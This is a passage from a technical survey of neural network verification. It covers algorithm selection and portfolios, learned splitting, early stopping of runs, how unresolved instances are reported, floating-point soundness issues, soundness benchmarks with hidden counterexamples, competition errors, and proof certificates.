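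Almost all of the portfolio's gain on ACAS Xu comes from one instance, which the portfolio solved and the default did not. The default's score for that instance is therefore ten times the 14,400-second limit. This penalty adds 837 seconds to the default's mean over the benchmark's 172 instances, and the two means differ by 871 seconds.

Building each portfolio took 192 hours, plus time for validation. For each MNIST network, tuning used 184 images and the test used the remaining images with the same network, so the test didn't show how well the portfolio works on a new network. ACAS Xu provides a slightly harder test because tuning used 20 of the 172 combinations of network and property, which left out most of the 45 networks. However, the networks share a structure and a task, and the gain on them was small apart from that one instance.

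### Predicting which setting will be fastest

A portfolio of four settings uses four cores, but only one setting produces the answer. Kareem tested whether a program could pick that setting in advance, using König's four settings for MIPVerify on the MNIST network with one hidden layer.

The features came from the MILP problem that MIPVerify creates for each image. One set had 81 features and the other 363, after Kareem removed duplicates and features that never varied. Some features only count variables or constraints, while others require a solver to simplify the problem or start solving it. Kareem used AutoFolio as the selector, which tries several prediction methods and tunes itself. He allowed 48 hours for tuning and used tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine-tenths of the 10,000 images and tests on the rest, repeating until every image has been tested.

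None of the selectors beat the single best setting. That setting had a mean PAR-10 score of 16,483 CPU seconds, while the selectors trained on the full image set scored between 16,503 and 16,610, with closed gaps from −0.01 to −0.08. They picked the fastest setting for 29% to 32% of the images, whereas always picking the setting that was most often fastest would have been right for 33%.

The time needed to compute features explains little of this, since leaving it out changed the closed gap only from −0.077 to −0.070. When Kareem gave AutoFolio the true running times as features, it closed 99% of the gap. The selector therefore worked, but the original features did not contain enough information to tell the four settings apart.

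Perfect selection would also have gained little, because the virtual best scored 14,831 seconds, only 10% below the single best setting. Selection helps more when the candidates differ more, and Kareem suggests selecting among different verifiers instead of different settings of one solver. The experiment used a single network, so it does not show whether a selector would work on other networks.

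The same features were much more useful for predicting the answer than for predicting the running time. Among images that the default setting solved, one model predicted with 98% accuracy whether the network was robust, though always guessing "robust" would have been right for 89% of them. Kareem considers accepting the most confident predictions without running a verifier, but this would give up soundness. A program can safely use the predictions to decide what to try first, because a verifier still has to establish the answer.

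### Goose

Scott, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Goose*, combined predictions of running time and of the answer in one system. Goose calls other solvers and uses its predictions only to decide which to run, in what order and for how long. It has 14 procedures to choose from:

- six complete methods, namely Reluplex, nnenum and direct translations for two MILP solvers (Gurobi and SCIP) and two SMT solvers (cvc5 and z3)
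- four attacks, two of which use gradient steps and two random inputs
- four incomplete methods, which combine bounds from the software library behind α,β-CROWN with Gurobi or SCIP

Goose handles an instance in five steps:

1. It rewrites the property as a set of simpler questions. For the handwritten 7 in the first section, there would be nine, one for each other digit.
2. It computes about 500 features for each question. A neural network uses them to predict each procedure's running time and the probability that a counterexample exists.
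3. It starts with the question most likely to have a counterexample, because a single one refutes the whole property.
4. It runs the procedures in order of predicted time and gives the largest share of the available time to those it expects to be fastest.
5. If any question remains open, it begins another round with a longer limit, which grows exponentially.

The growing limits are based on the observation that running times are usually either very short or very long. In the example with A and B, suppose a program runs A and then B for 5 seconds each, then for 10, 20 and 40 seconds, starting from scratch each time. It solves the first two instances in 20 seconds each and the third in 140, for a total of 180 seconds. This is slower than running A and B in parallel but much faster than the 1,220 seconds for A alone, and it requires no predictions.

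To train the model, Scott and colleagues generated 10,000 instances at random and ran every procedure on each with a 30-second limit. If every run had reached the limit, the runs would have taken about 49 days on one machine. Training the neural network took two hours on a GPU.

Goose was tested on more than 800 instances from the 2021 competition. The table gives the PAR-2 totals for Goose and some of the tools that entered that year.

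| Tool | PAR-2 total |
|---|---|
| Goose | 42,917 |
| α,β-CROWN | 81,456 |
| VeriNet | 96,584 |
| ERAN | 143,569 |
| Marabou | 285,863 |
| nnenum | 333,131 |

Goose's total was 47% lower than that of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition and was not among Goose's 14 procedures. Goose could call nnenum and, through Marabou, Reluplex. Its total was less than a sixth of either Marabou's or nnenum's alone, so the combination was clearly much stronger than these two parts.

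Scott and colleagues' evaluation of Goose does not show how much of the gain came from learning, because it includes no version without the predictions, without the growing limits or with fewer procedures. They found that incomplete methods were especially effective in the first round and that gradient attacks worked extremely well on false properties, so a fixed schedule that began with attacks and fast bounds might have achieved much of the same improvement. They also do not give the single best or virtual best result for the 14 procedures, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the two Goose closed.

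PAR-2 totals also make it hard to tell how many more instances Goose solved. If every instance had a 600-second limit, 32 fewer timeouts would account for the entire difference between Goose and α,β-CROWN, and with shorter limits it would take more than 32.

Scott and colleagues tested their model on unfamiliar problems better than the other selection studies did, because they trained it on randomly generated instances and tested it on instances from a competition. They take the results as evidence that the model did not overfit. But they used only one competition, and if attacks and fast bounds solved most of the instances, good results on new problems would not require accurate predictions.

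The baseline is also old, since the 2021 version of α,β-CROWN did not yet have cutting planes. Spek noted in late 2023 that Goose had no public implementation, which made it hard for others to repeat or update the comparison.

### Learned decisions inside a verifier

A model can also make the smaller decisions within one verifier, such as how to bound a case or where to split it. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) introduced Charon, a tool that searches for counterexamples with gradient-based optimisation and for proofs with abstract domains. In the proof search, a learned policy chooses the abstract domain and how to split the region.

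The small network from the first section shows why it makes sense to choose these together. The table gives the number of bounds needed to prove y ≤ 2.5 by repeatedly halving the range of one input.

| Domain | Splitting x₁ | Splitting x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | never succeeds | 7 |
| Linear bounds | 5 | 7 |

With intervals, any box that includes x₁ = 1 and the full range of x₂ has an upper bound of 4, however narrow its range of x₁. Splitting x₂ into quarters lowers the bound to 2.5. With linear bounds, splitting x₁ is better, as in the section on combined methods. A rule that chose which input to split without considering the domain would therefore be wrong for one of them.

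Charon is sound and *δ-complete*, which is slightly weaker than complete. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an input that comes within a small tolerance δ of breaking it. Anderson and colleagues found that it significantly outperformed AI2, Reluplex and ReluVal on hundreds of benchmarks. They tested the whole tool, including its search for counterexamples, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the learned policy. The baselines also predate GPU-based branch-and-bound.

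*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the order in which a verifier splits neurons. A poor order can create exponentially many cases. The method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, estimates how much each choice will help in the long run. It first learns from recorded decisions and then improves by trial and error. It substantially reduced the average verification time and the number of iterations compared with modern splitting rules.

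The method is intended for many related queries about the same network. This makes training easier, because the model can learn which neurons matter in that network, and it spreads the training time over many queries. Success in this setting is not evidence that the learned rule would work on a new network. The method is most relevant to users who check hundreds of properties of one controller or classifier.

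### Configuring α,β-CROWN automatically

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, still depends heavily on experts to choose good settings. According to Spek, its team used different settings for each benchmark in one of the annual competitions, and sometimes more than one set per benchmark. A user with a new kind of network has no such settings to start from.

Automatic configuration could close this gap, and researchers have begun to work on it for this tool. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) cites Kaulen and Hoos's "Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN", from the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification.

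Auto-Verify exposed only 14 of α,β-CROWN's settings, but Spek found that many combinations of them still caused crashes. Some settings were valid only for certain network structures, and the documentation did not clearly define the permitted ranges. Spek recommends that developers specify these ranges precisely so that a search does not waste time on invalid combinations.

### Deciding whether training is worthwhile

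If training takes T seconds and saves an average of s seconds per instance, it saves time overall only after T/s instances. The default portfolio in Auto-Verify saved about 7.3 seconds per MNIST instance. At that rate, recovering the 24 hours that Hydra spent choosing the portfolio's members would take nearly 12,000 instances. Someone with a few hundred instances would do better to run two or three complementary tools in parallel with their default settings, or to use a fixed schedule that starts with an attack and fast bounds.

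A selector is more attractive when there are many instances and the best verifier varies predictably between them. Before relying on one, a user should compare it with the single best verifier and with a portfolio given the same total compute, counting the time spent computing features. The test should also hold out whole networks from training, not just some of the images, because a selector trained on other images for the same network may have learned only which verifier suits that network, which doesn't help with a new one.

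## Deciding when to stop and reporting unresolved cases

A run stops as soon as it settles its instance, but continues until the time limit if it can't. A small share of hard instances can therefore use most of the computing time. Ladner and colleagues report 2,994 timeouts for Kaulen's six certified classifiers. These were only 5% of the runs but, at 1,000 seconds each, took about 832 hours. The other 57,006 runs would have had to average 53 seconds each to take as long.

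### Where the time goes

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, timed three verifiers on eleven sets of image-classification problems, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. On a set of 500 CIFAR-10 instances from a competition benchmark named after Marabou, α,β-CROWN settled 193 in a total of about half an hour. The other 307, at 600 seconds each, took 51.2 of the 51.7 hours it spent on the set. Over all eleven sets, unsettled runs took nearly nine-tenths of α,β-CROWN's time.

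SMT solvers show the same pattern. In one experiment from *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Marabou had 1,800 seconds for each of 500 MNIST instances. It solved 183 of them in an average of 100 seconds each, or about 5 hours in total. If the other 317 all ran to the limit, they took 158 hours.

The search grows exponentially with the number of neuron splits. If a verifier closes 1,000 cases per second and a proof needs every combination of k splits, the proof takes about a second for k = 10, about 17 minutes for k = 20, and about 12 days for k = 30. So a time limit ten times as long allows only about three more splits.

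Real searches are less regular, but few instances finish late. On the Marabou set, each verifier solved only 11 to 15 instances after the first ten seconds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that α,β-CROWN solved the vast majority of its competition instances within five minutes, and few after that. But many competition instances have time limits below five minutes, which partly explains why so few were solved later.

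### Predicting a timeout during the search

Kaulen, König and Hoos used these recordings to test whether a program could predict early that a run would time out. Every ten seconds, their method reads features from the search and passes them to a classifier trained for that point in the run. The classifier is a random forest of 200 decision trees whose combined output estimates the probability that the run will time out. If the estimate exceeds a threshold θ, the program stops the run and reports "unknown". Stopping a run that would have finished loses an answer, but the verifier remains sound because stopping early can't produce a false one.

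Some features stay fixed throughout the run, such as the initial bounds, the number of unstable neurons and how close the attack came to a counterexample. Others track the search:

- the number of cases created and the number already bounded
- the share of cases closed
- the current worst bound
- the depth of the splits
- the time taken by the latest GPU batch

For α,β-CROWN, the numbers of cases and the current lower bound mattered most. The number of unstable neurons mattered little, probably because the runs were too short to split on all of them.

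Among runs that lasted more than ten seconds, the classifiers with θ = 0.99 caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly flagged 5% of the solvable runs. Running time fell by an average of 64% across the verifiers and problem sets. The table gives the totals for α,β-CROWN on all 7,519 instances.

| Stopping rule | Total time | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|
| 600-second limit only | 326 hours | 5,785 |
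| θ = 0.99 | 71 hours | 5,768 |
| θ = 0.9 | 49 hours | 5,744 |
| θ = 0.5 | 35 hours | 5,625 |

Each further answer takes longer to get. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 recovers 119 answers at about 7 minutes each, and raising it to 0.99 recovers 24 more at about 56 minutes each. Never stopping early recovers the last 17 at about 15 hours each.

Ten of those 17 came from one MNIST network on which α,β-CROWN settled 979 of 980 instances. Early stopping helps little when timeouts are rare. The classifiers had only one timeout to learn from here, and they stopped solvable runs while saving only a quarter of an hour.

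The savings also leave out the time spent collecting training data. A classifier learns from instances that have already run to completion or to the limit, and these tests used four-fifths of each problem set for training. The method therefore saves time overall only when many similar instances remain. Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each verifier and problem set, so their results don't show whether a classifier would work on an unfamiliar network. They also simulated the stopping rule on recorded runs instead of stopping live ones.

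König presents the same study in his thesis with slightly different figures, such as 85% of timeouts caught. He concludes that timeouts are predictable but that exact running times seem impossible to extrapolate to new instances. Kaulen and colleagues had tried to predict running times from the features at ten seconds. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For α,β-CROWN, R² was 0.88 on one MNIST network but −0.13 on the Marabou set.

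A predicted timeout therefore means only that 600 seconds won't be enough. König leaves the question of whether an hour would be enough to future work, which would need records of much longer runs. He also suggests using the classifiers to drop verifiers that are predicted to time out from a parallel portfolio, but the verifiers in his study solved too similar a set of instances for a portfolio to help much.

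### A shorter limit for every instance

The 64% saving is relative to a 600-second limit. Lowering the limit for every instance also saves time and needs no training data. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tested this on CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for networks trained with MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for those trained with SABR, a related method. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although the paper describes the reduction as more than tenfold.

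With shorter time limits, certified accuracy fell, but mostly the same networks still offered the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was needed for this to hold. A short limit is therefore good enough for comparing training settings, while measuring the final certified accuracy of the chosen network requires a longer one. Short limits are riskier for comparing networks of different sizes, because they may favour the smaller ones. Using growing limits, as Goose does, avoids having to choose a single limit in advance.

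### How unresolved cases widen a result

Certified accuracy counts every unresolved image as not robust. If C is the certified accuracy and U is the share of unresolved images, the network's true robust accuracy lies between C and C + U. For Kaulen's six networks, this gives the following ranges.

| Dataset and ε | Standard network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04–72.62% | 60.28–74.61% |
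| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49–36.83% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81–30.17% | 28.35–32.36% |

The two ranges overlap in every row, so the results don't settle which network in any pair is more robust.

The upper ends are calculated as if every timeout fell on a correctly classified image. Kaulen's runs also included misclassified images, but these should rarely time out, because a misclassified image is itself a counterexample when the property requires the true label. If some did time out, the true upper end is lower, but the range still contains the right value.

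On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, if the same share of unresolved images is robust for both networks, the wide network is more robust only if that share exceeds 74%. The share could be that high, since the verifier's initial attack found no counterexample for these images, but the runs don't establish it. Testing more images wouldn't help much, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is only about one percentage point in each direction, while the unresolved cases leave gaps of 6.6 and 14.3 points.

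Some researchers leave unresolved cases out of their statistics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for robustness checks with a 45-second limit on branch-and-bound, and reports timeout rates of 1% to 1.6% on three image datasets and 5% on an aircraft-taxiing task. Omitting so few cases changes little. But omitting unresolved cases for Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 would give robustness rates of 70.7% for the standard network and 70.4% for the wide one, making them look almost equal. These rates would apply to all the images only if unresolved images were robust as often as resolved ones. There is no reason to expect that, since the resolved images include nearly all the misclassified ones.

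An attack can lower the upper end of the range, because every counterexample it finds removes an image from the unresolved group. Fast bounds and an attack can together give a range without exact search, which is needed only to narrow it. For one MTL-IBP network in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, CROWN proved 50.09% of the images robust and 68.76% withstood the attack, so the true figure lies between the two.

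The reason for each failure also matters. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examined inconclusive results from several verifiers with a 900-second limit. More than half were timeouts, but almost a third came within the first few seconds, which suggests that the tools had rejected those instances. A different tool might resolve them, but more time would not.

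A useful report gives the numbers of proved, refuted and unresolved instances, along with the time limit and the hardware. It also separates timeouts from memory failures, unsupported operations, inconclusive bounds and runs that a predictor stopped early.

### What to do with an unresolved instance

Giving the verifier more time leaves the original question unchanged, but the rate of new answers falls quickly. It helps if the verifier can continue from the cases it left open. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that saves these cases and starts later, related queries from them. This usually speeds up verification substantially, but it can slow it down when there are too many saved cases.

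**Tighter reasoning** also leaves the verification question unchanged but takes more work per case, though the extra work can be small. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a step to α,β-CROWN that probes neurons for logical implications between them. On four image benchmarks, the verifier proved more true properties and took less time on average, even though probing used 0.2% to 6% of the running time. Looking ahead before each split gave more mixed results in Marabou. With the BaBSR splitting rule, the number of solved instances rose from 30 to 47 on one benchmark and from 183 to 192 on another, but fell from 370 to 369 on a third.

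**A smaller region** gives a weaker guarantee that may still be useful. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies that an image keeps its label when an attacker can change a few pixels to any values. It verified 99.8% of the instances with three changed pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. Two especially difficult networks were tested only with three pixels, and the drop would probably have been steeper if they had also been tested with four and five.

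A run that splits inputs may have proved the property on part of the region when it stops. If the attempt to prove y ≤ 2.5 on the small network stopped after the first split, at x₁ = 0, the property would be proved for x₁ ≤ 0 and unresolved for the rest. Someone who controls the system's inputs could restrict them to the proved part.

**Retraining** can make a network easier to verify, but it can also reduce accuracy, and any earlier proofs have to be redone because the network has changed. A table in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* compares one CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds alone with one trained with MTL-IBP. At ε = 2/255, the first took an average of 7.4 seconds per image to verify, and the second took 47 seconds.

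| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |

The network from the faster group was less accurate and had fewer proofs. Verification can be quick because many of a network's images have counterexamples that are easy to find, so speed is a poor goal by itself.

**A probabilistic guarantee** does not cover every input. NNV and its Python successor, n2v, both offer methods based on *conformal prediction*, which uses a random sample to bound how often new random inputs will behave differently. NNV's developers report that their probabilistic method scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact analysis.

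In the simplest version, the program draws n random inputs from the region and records the largest output. If it then draws another input the same way, the probability that the new output exceeds that maximum is at most 1/(n + 1), or about 1% for 100 samples. This guarantee does not depend on the network's structure, so it holds for networks of any size.

The 1% guarantee can hold even if the property is false. On the small network, y ≤ 1.99 fails for about one random point in 400, so 100 samples would miss every counterexample 78% of the time. The guarantee would still be correct, because it covers the whole sampling procedure and allows for rare exceptions, but an attacker could look for those exceptions.

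A probabilistic guarantee is better suited to random disturbances, such as sensor noise, than to attacks, and only if the samples follow the same distribution as the disturbances. The instance itself remains unresolved, so in a report the result belongs in a separate category from "proved", along with the sampling distribution, the number of samples and the probability.

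## Checking that an answer can be trusted

A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check because it may depend on thousands of closed cases. The theorems that show a method is sound also assume exact real arithmetic and bug-free code, while real verifiers round numbers and have bugs.

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps about 7 significant digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision. Each operation rounds its result to fit. The errors are tiny, but they affect solvers and abstract domains differently.

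### Solver tolerances

A MILP solver accepts small violations of its constraints, often up to about one millionth, and values very close to 0 or 1 for a binary variable. In the encoding from the section on exact solvers, an inactive neuron has s = 0, and the constraint a ≤ u·s forces its output to 0. If the solver accepts s = 0.00001 as zero, the output can reach 0.00002 when u = 2. With very loose bounds of −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, it can reach 10. Tight bounds therefore limit numerical errors as well as the amount of search.

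That kind of error produces a false counterexample, which can be detected by running the network on it. Tolerances can also produce a false proof. When a solver maximises y, it normally stops once its best solution and its upper bound are close enough. On the small network, where the true maximum is 2, it might stop with a best solution of 1.9999 and an upper bound of 2. The property y ≤ 1.99995 is false, but a verifier that checked only the best solution would report it as proved. Rounding can also make the solver reject a case that contains a solution.

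Numerical problems in a MILP solver can make a verifier unsound even if its method is exact on paper. Zombori and colleagues exploited such problems in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). Verifiers that rely only on bound propagation don't have this particular weakness.

Solver problems can also cause errors without an attacker. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench* that Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, but the results turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

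### Rounding outward

An abstract domain can stay sound despite rounding if it always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal places and adds three values that can each reach 1/3, so the true maximum of the sum is 1. Rounding each upper bound to the nearest value gives 0.333 + 0.333 + 0.333 = 0.999, which would falsely prove that the sum stays below 0.9995. Rounding up gives 0.334 + 0.334 + 0.334 = 1.002, which is looser but correct.

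PyRAT accounts for rounding errors by rounding outward at every operation. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* explains that this mode works only on a CPU, not a GPU, and that users can turn it off for a faster analysis. Szász and colleagues cite DeepZ and DeepPoly as methods that also account for rounding. The competition entry for α,β-CROWN lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but does not mention outward rounding. Using 64 bits makes rounding errors much smaller but does not eliminate them.

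*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that these errors can matter. Jia and Rinard developed techniques that efficiently find evidence that a verifier is unsound, and used them against two verifiers. Szász and colleagues point out that the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

### The network that actually runs

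A sound bound on the real-valued network may not hold for the program that actually runs. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in single precision, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 again.

An attacker can exploit this difference by adding 10·ReLU(1 − d) to the output of the small network, where d is the result of the first sum. In exact arithmetic d = 1, so the extra term is 0 and the property y ≤ 2.5 is still true. In single precision d = 0, so the deployed network adds 10 to every output. A verifier that correctly bounds the real-valued network will prove a property that the deployed network always violates.

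Outward rounding helps here only if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network. The verifier then bounds d between 0 and 2, a range that includes the deployed value. If the verifier adds the terms in the other order, it gets exactly 1 and misses the switch. GPUs and other parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues built networks with switches of this kind, which respond to the precision or the order of operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They say they know of no method that is sound when the order can vary at random, though some developers claim to have one.

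These backdoors are mainly a concern with networks from untrusted sources. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so it matters most when a property holds by a very small margin. Still, Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which changing the order of operations was enough to create adversarial inputs.

One possible remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. Another is to include floating-point execution in the guarantee, which is the subject of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Lipschitz methods bound how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes.

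### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Ordinary bugs in a verifier, like rounding, can cause false proofs. These bugs are hard to notice when no tool can find a counterexample to the property. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. One part of the training made the network misclassify the chosen points by a small margin, while the other made it resist attacks everywhere else.

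They then attacked each network with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 gradient steps each, plus a second suite of attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that neither found. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs, and any claimed proof on these instances is false. Zhou and colleagues also included ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every property was false.

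The table gives the number of false proofs with a limit of 100 seconds per instance, calculated from the percentages in the paper. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers, which had 20 of the hidden counterexamples.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
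| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 of 206 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 of 186 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | none |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling incorrectly. This operation slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library's code was written as if the window always moved by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when the window moved by a different distance. Someone who used NeuralSAT to confirm a result from α,β-CROWN could therefore have received the same wrong answer from both tools. The developers have since fixed the bug.

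Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

A score of zero doesn't by itself show that a verifier can be trusted, because a verifier that never proves anything would also score zero. PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary instances for the networks with one convolutional layer and ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved 45%.

The competition has used versions of this benchmark since 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance that year was false, so a tool that proved one probably had a bug. The 2026 version also includes true properties. Tools proved 14 of its 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN refuted nearly all the others. A verifier that finds a counterexample never has to attempt a proof, so the benchmark becomes a weaker test of soundness as attacks improve.

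A simpler check is to run the network on sample inputs and confirm that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, does this to detect errors in its own bounds.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. The table covers the regular track.

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
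|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | many benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Only Agate's developer gives a cause, a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples the tool returned. Those answers were therefore invalid refutations, not false proofs.

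For most of the other tools, the report doesn't show which kind of error occurred. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors were on satisfiable formulas, so each was either a false proof or an input that failed the check. α,β-CROWN's error was probably an invalid counterexample, since no tool settled that instance and the organisers reject a proof only when another tool has a valid counterexample.

This rule also lets false proofs earn points. SobolBox, which reports "unsat" without a proof, received credit for 204 such answers and only two penalties. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's answers may be correct, but Marabou's perfect result on vision transformers in 2023 was incorrect. The benchmark's proposers removed most instances with counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound results.

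### How the competition checks counterexamples

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance. This could make a true property look false, so a proof and a refutation of the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and applied stricter rules:

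- The input must lie exactly within the region.
- If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overturns any proof.
- If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the answer earns full points but cannot overturn a proof.

For example, the property y ≤ 2.00005 is true on the small network. A tool that submits (1, 0) as a counterexample still earns points, even though y = 2 there, which is 0.00005 below the bound. A tool that proves the property also earns points. The input (1.00001, 0) is invalid because it lies outside the square.

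Two contradictory answers near the threshold can therefore both earn points, but the weaker one can't cause a penalty for a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also uses rounded arithmetic.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce a *certificate*, a record that lets a separate and much simpler program check the proof. Gokavarapu describes one based on Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying each one by a suitable non-negative number and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction.

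To prove y ≤ 3.5 on the small network, the verifier assumes y ≥ 3.5 and uses the upper edges of the two triangles:

- a₁ − ½x₁ − ½x₂ ≤ 1
- a₂ − ½x₁ + ½x₂ ≤ 1
- x₁ ≤ 1
- −a₁ − a₂ ≤ −3.5

With every multiplier equal to 1, the left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −0.5. This gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so the property is true. In general, for inequalities Av ≤ b, the certificate is a list of multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. The checker needs only multiplication and addition, which it can do with exact fractions. The check is valid even if the solver that found the multipliers has bugs.

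The same inequalities don't prove y ≤ 2.5, because their total becomes 0 ≤ 0.5, which is not a contradiction. Proving this bound requires a certificate for each of the three closed cases in the earlier branch-and-bound search. The checker must also confirm that these cases cover the whole region and that the neuron bounds used to build the triangles are correct.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On ACAS Xu, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases with minimal overhead. NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on generating and checking proofs. A 2025 method by Elboher and colleagues produces proofs for verifiers that replace the network with a simpler abstract one. One proof shows that the abstract network satisfies the property, and another shows that the result carries over to the original.

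The low overhead on ACAS Xu may not carry over to larger searches, because a proof needs a certificate for every closed case. Cutting planes greatly reduced the number of branches in the results described in the section on combined methods. They could therefore make the proof much smaller, although the checker would also need a justification for each cut.

Fast bound propagation can in principle produce certificates too. Its bounds are sound for every allowed α and β, so a verifier could save their final values and a checker could recompute the bound with outward rounding. The search could then run quickly on a GPU, and only the final check would need careful arithmetic.

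Certificates still leave some risks. A checker would catch the average-pooling bug only if it derived the constraints from the network file instead of accepting the verifier's. A certificate for the real-valued network also doesn't cover ways the deployed network differs from it. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they can't be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

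For now, someone who must convince an outside party such as a regulator has a reason to prefer a verifier that produces certificates, even if it is slower. A fast verifier without certificates may be enough for comparing training settings, where an occasional wrong answer matters less.

### A checklist for using a result

- **Replay every counterexample.** Run it on the deployed network, with the same software and hardware, and check that the input lies exactly within the region after rounding.
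- **Cross-check important proofs with a different kind of method.** The second tool should not share a bounds library or solver with the first. PyRAT with outward rounding is one possible check on α,β-CROWN, whereas SuperSimple uses the same library. An attack on the deployed network is also worth running, although finding nothing doesn't confirm the proof.
- **Record the arithmetic.** Note the precision, the hardware, any solver tolerances, whether the verifier rounded outward and the exact versions of the software. Also record the margin by which the property holds, since a proof with a margin of 0.5 is much less sensitive to rounding than one with a margin of 0.000001.
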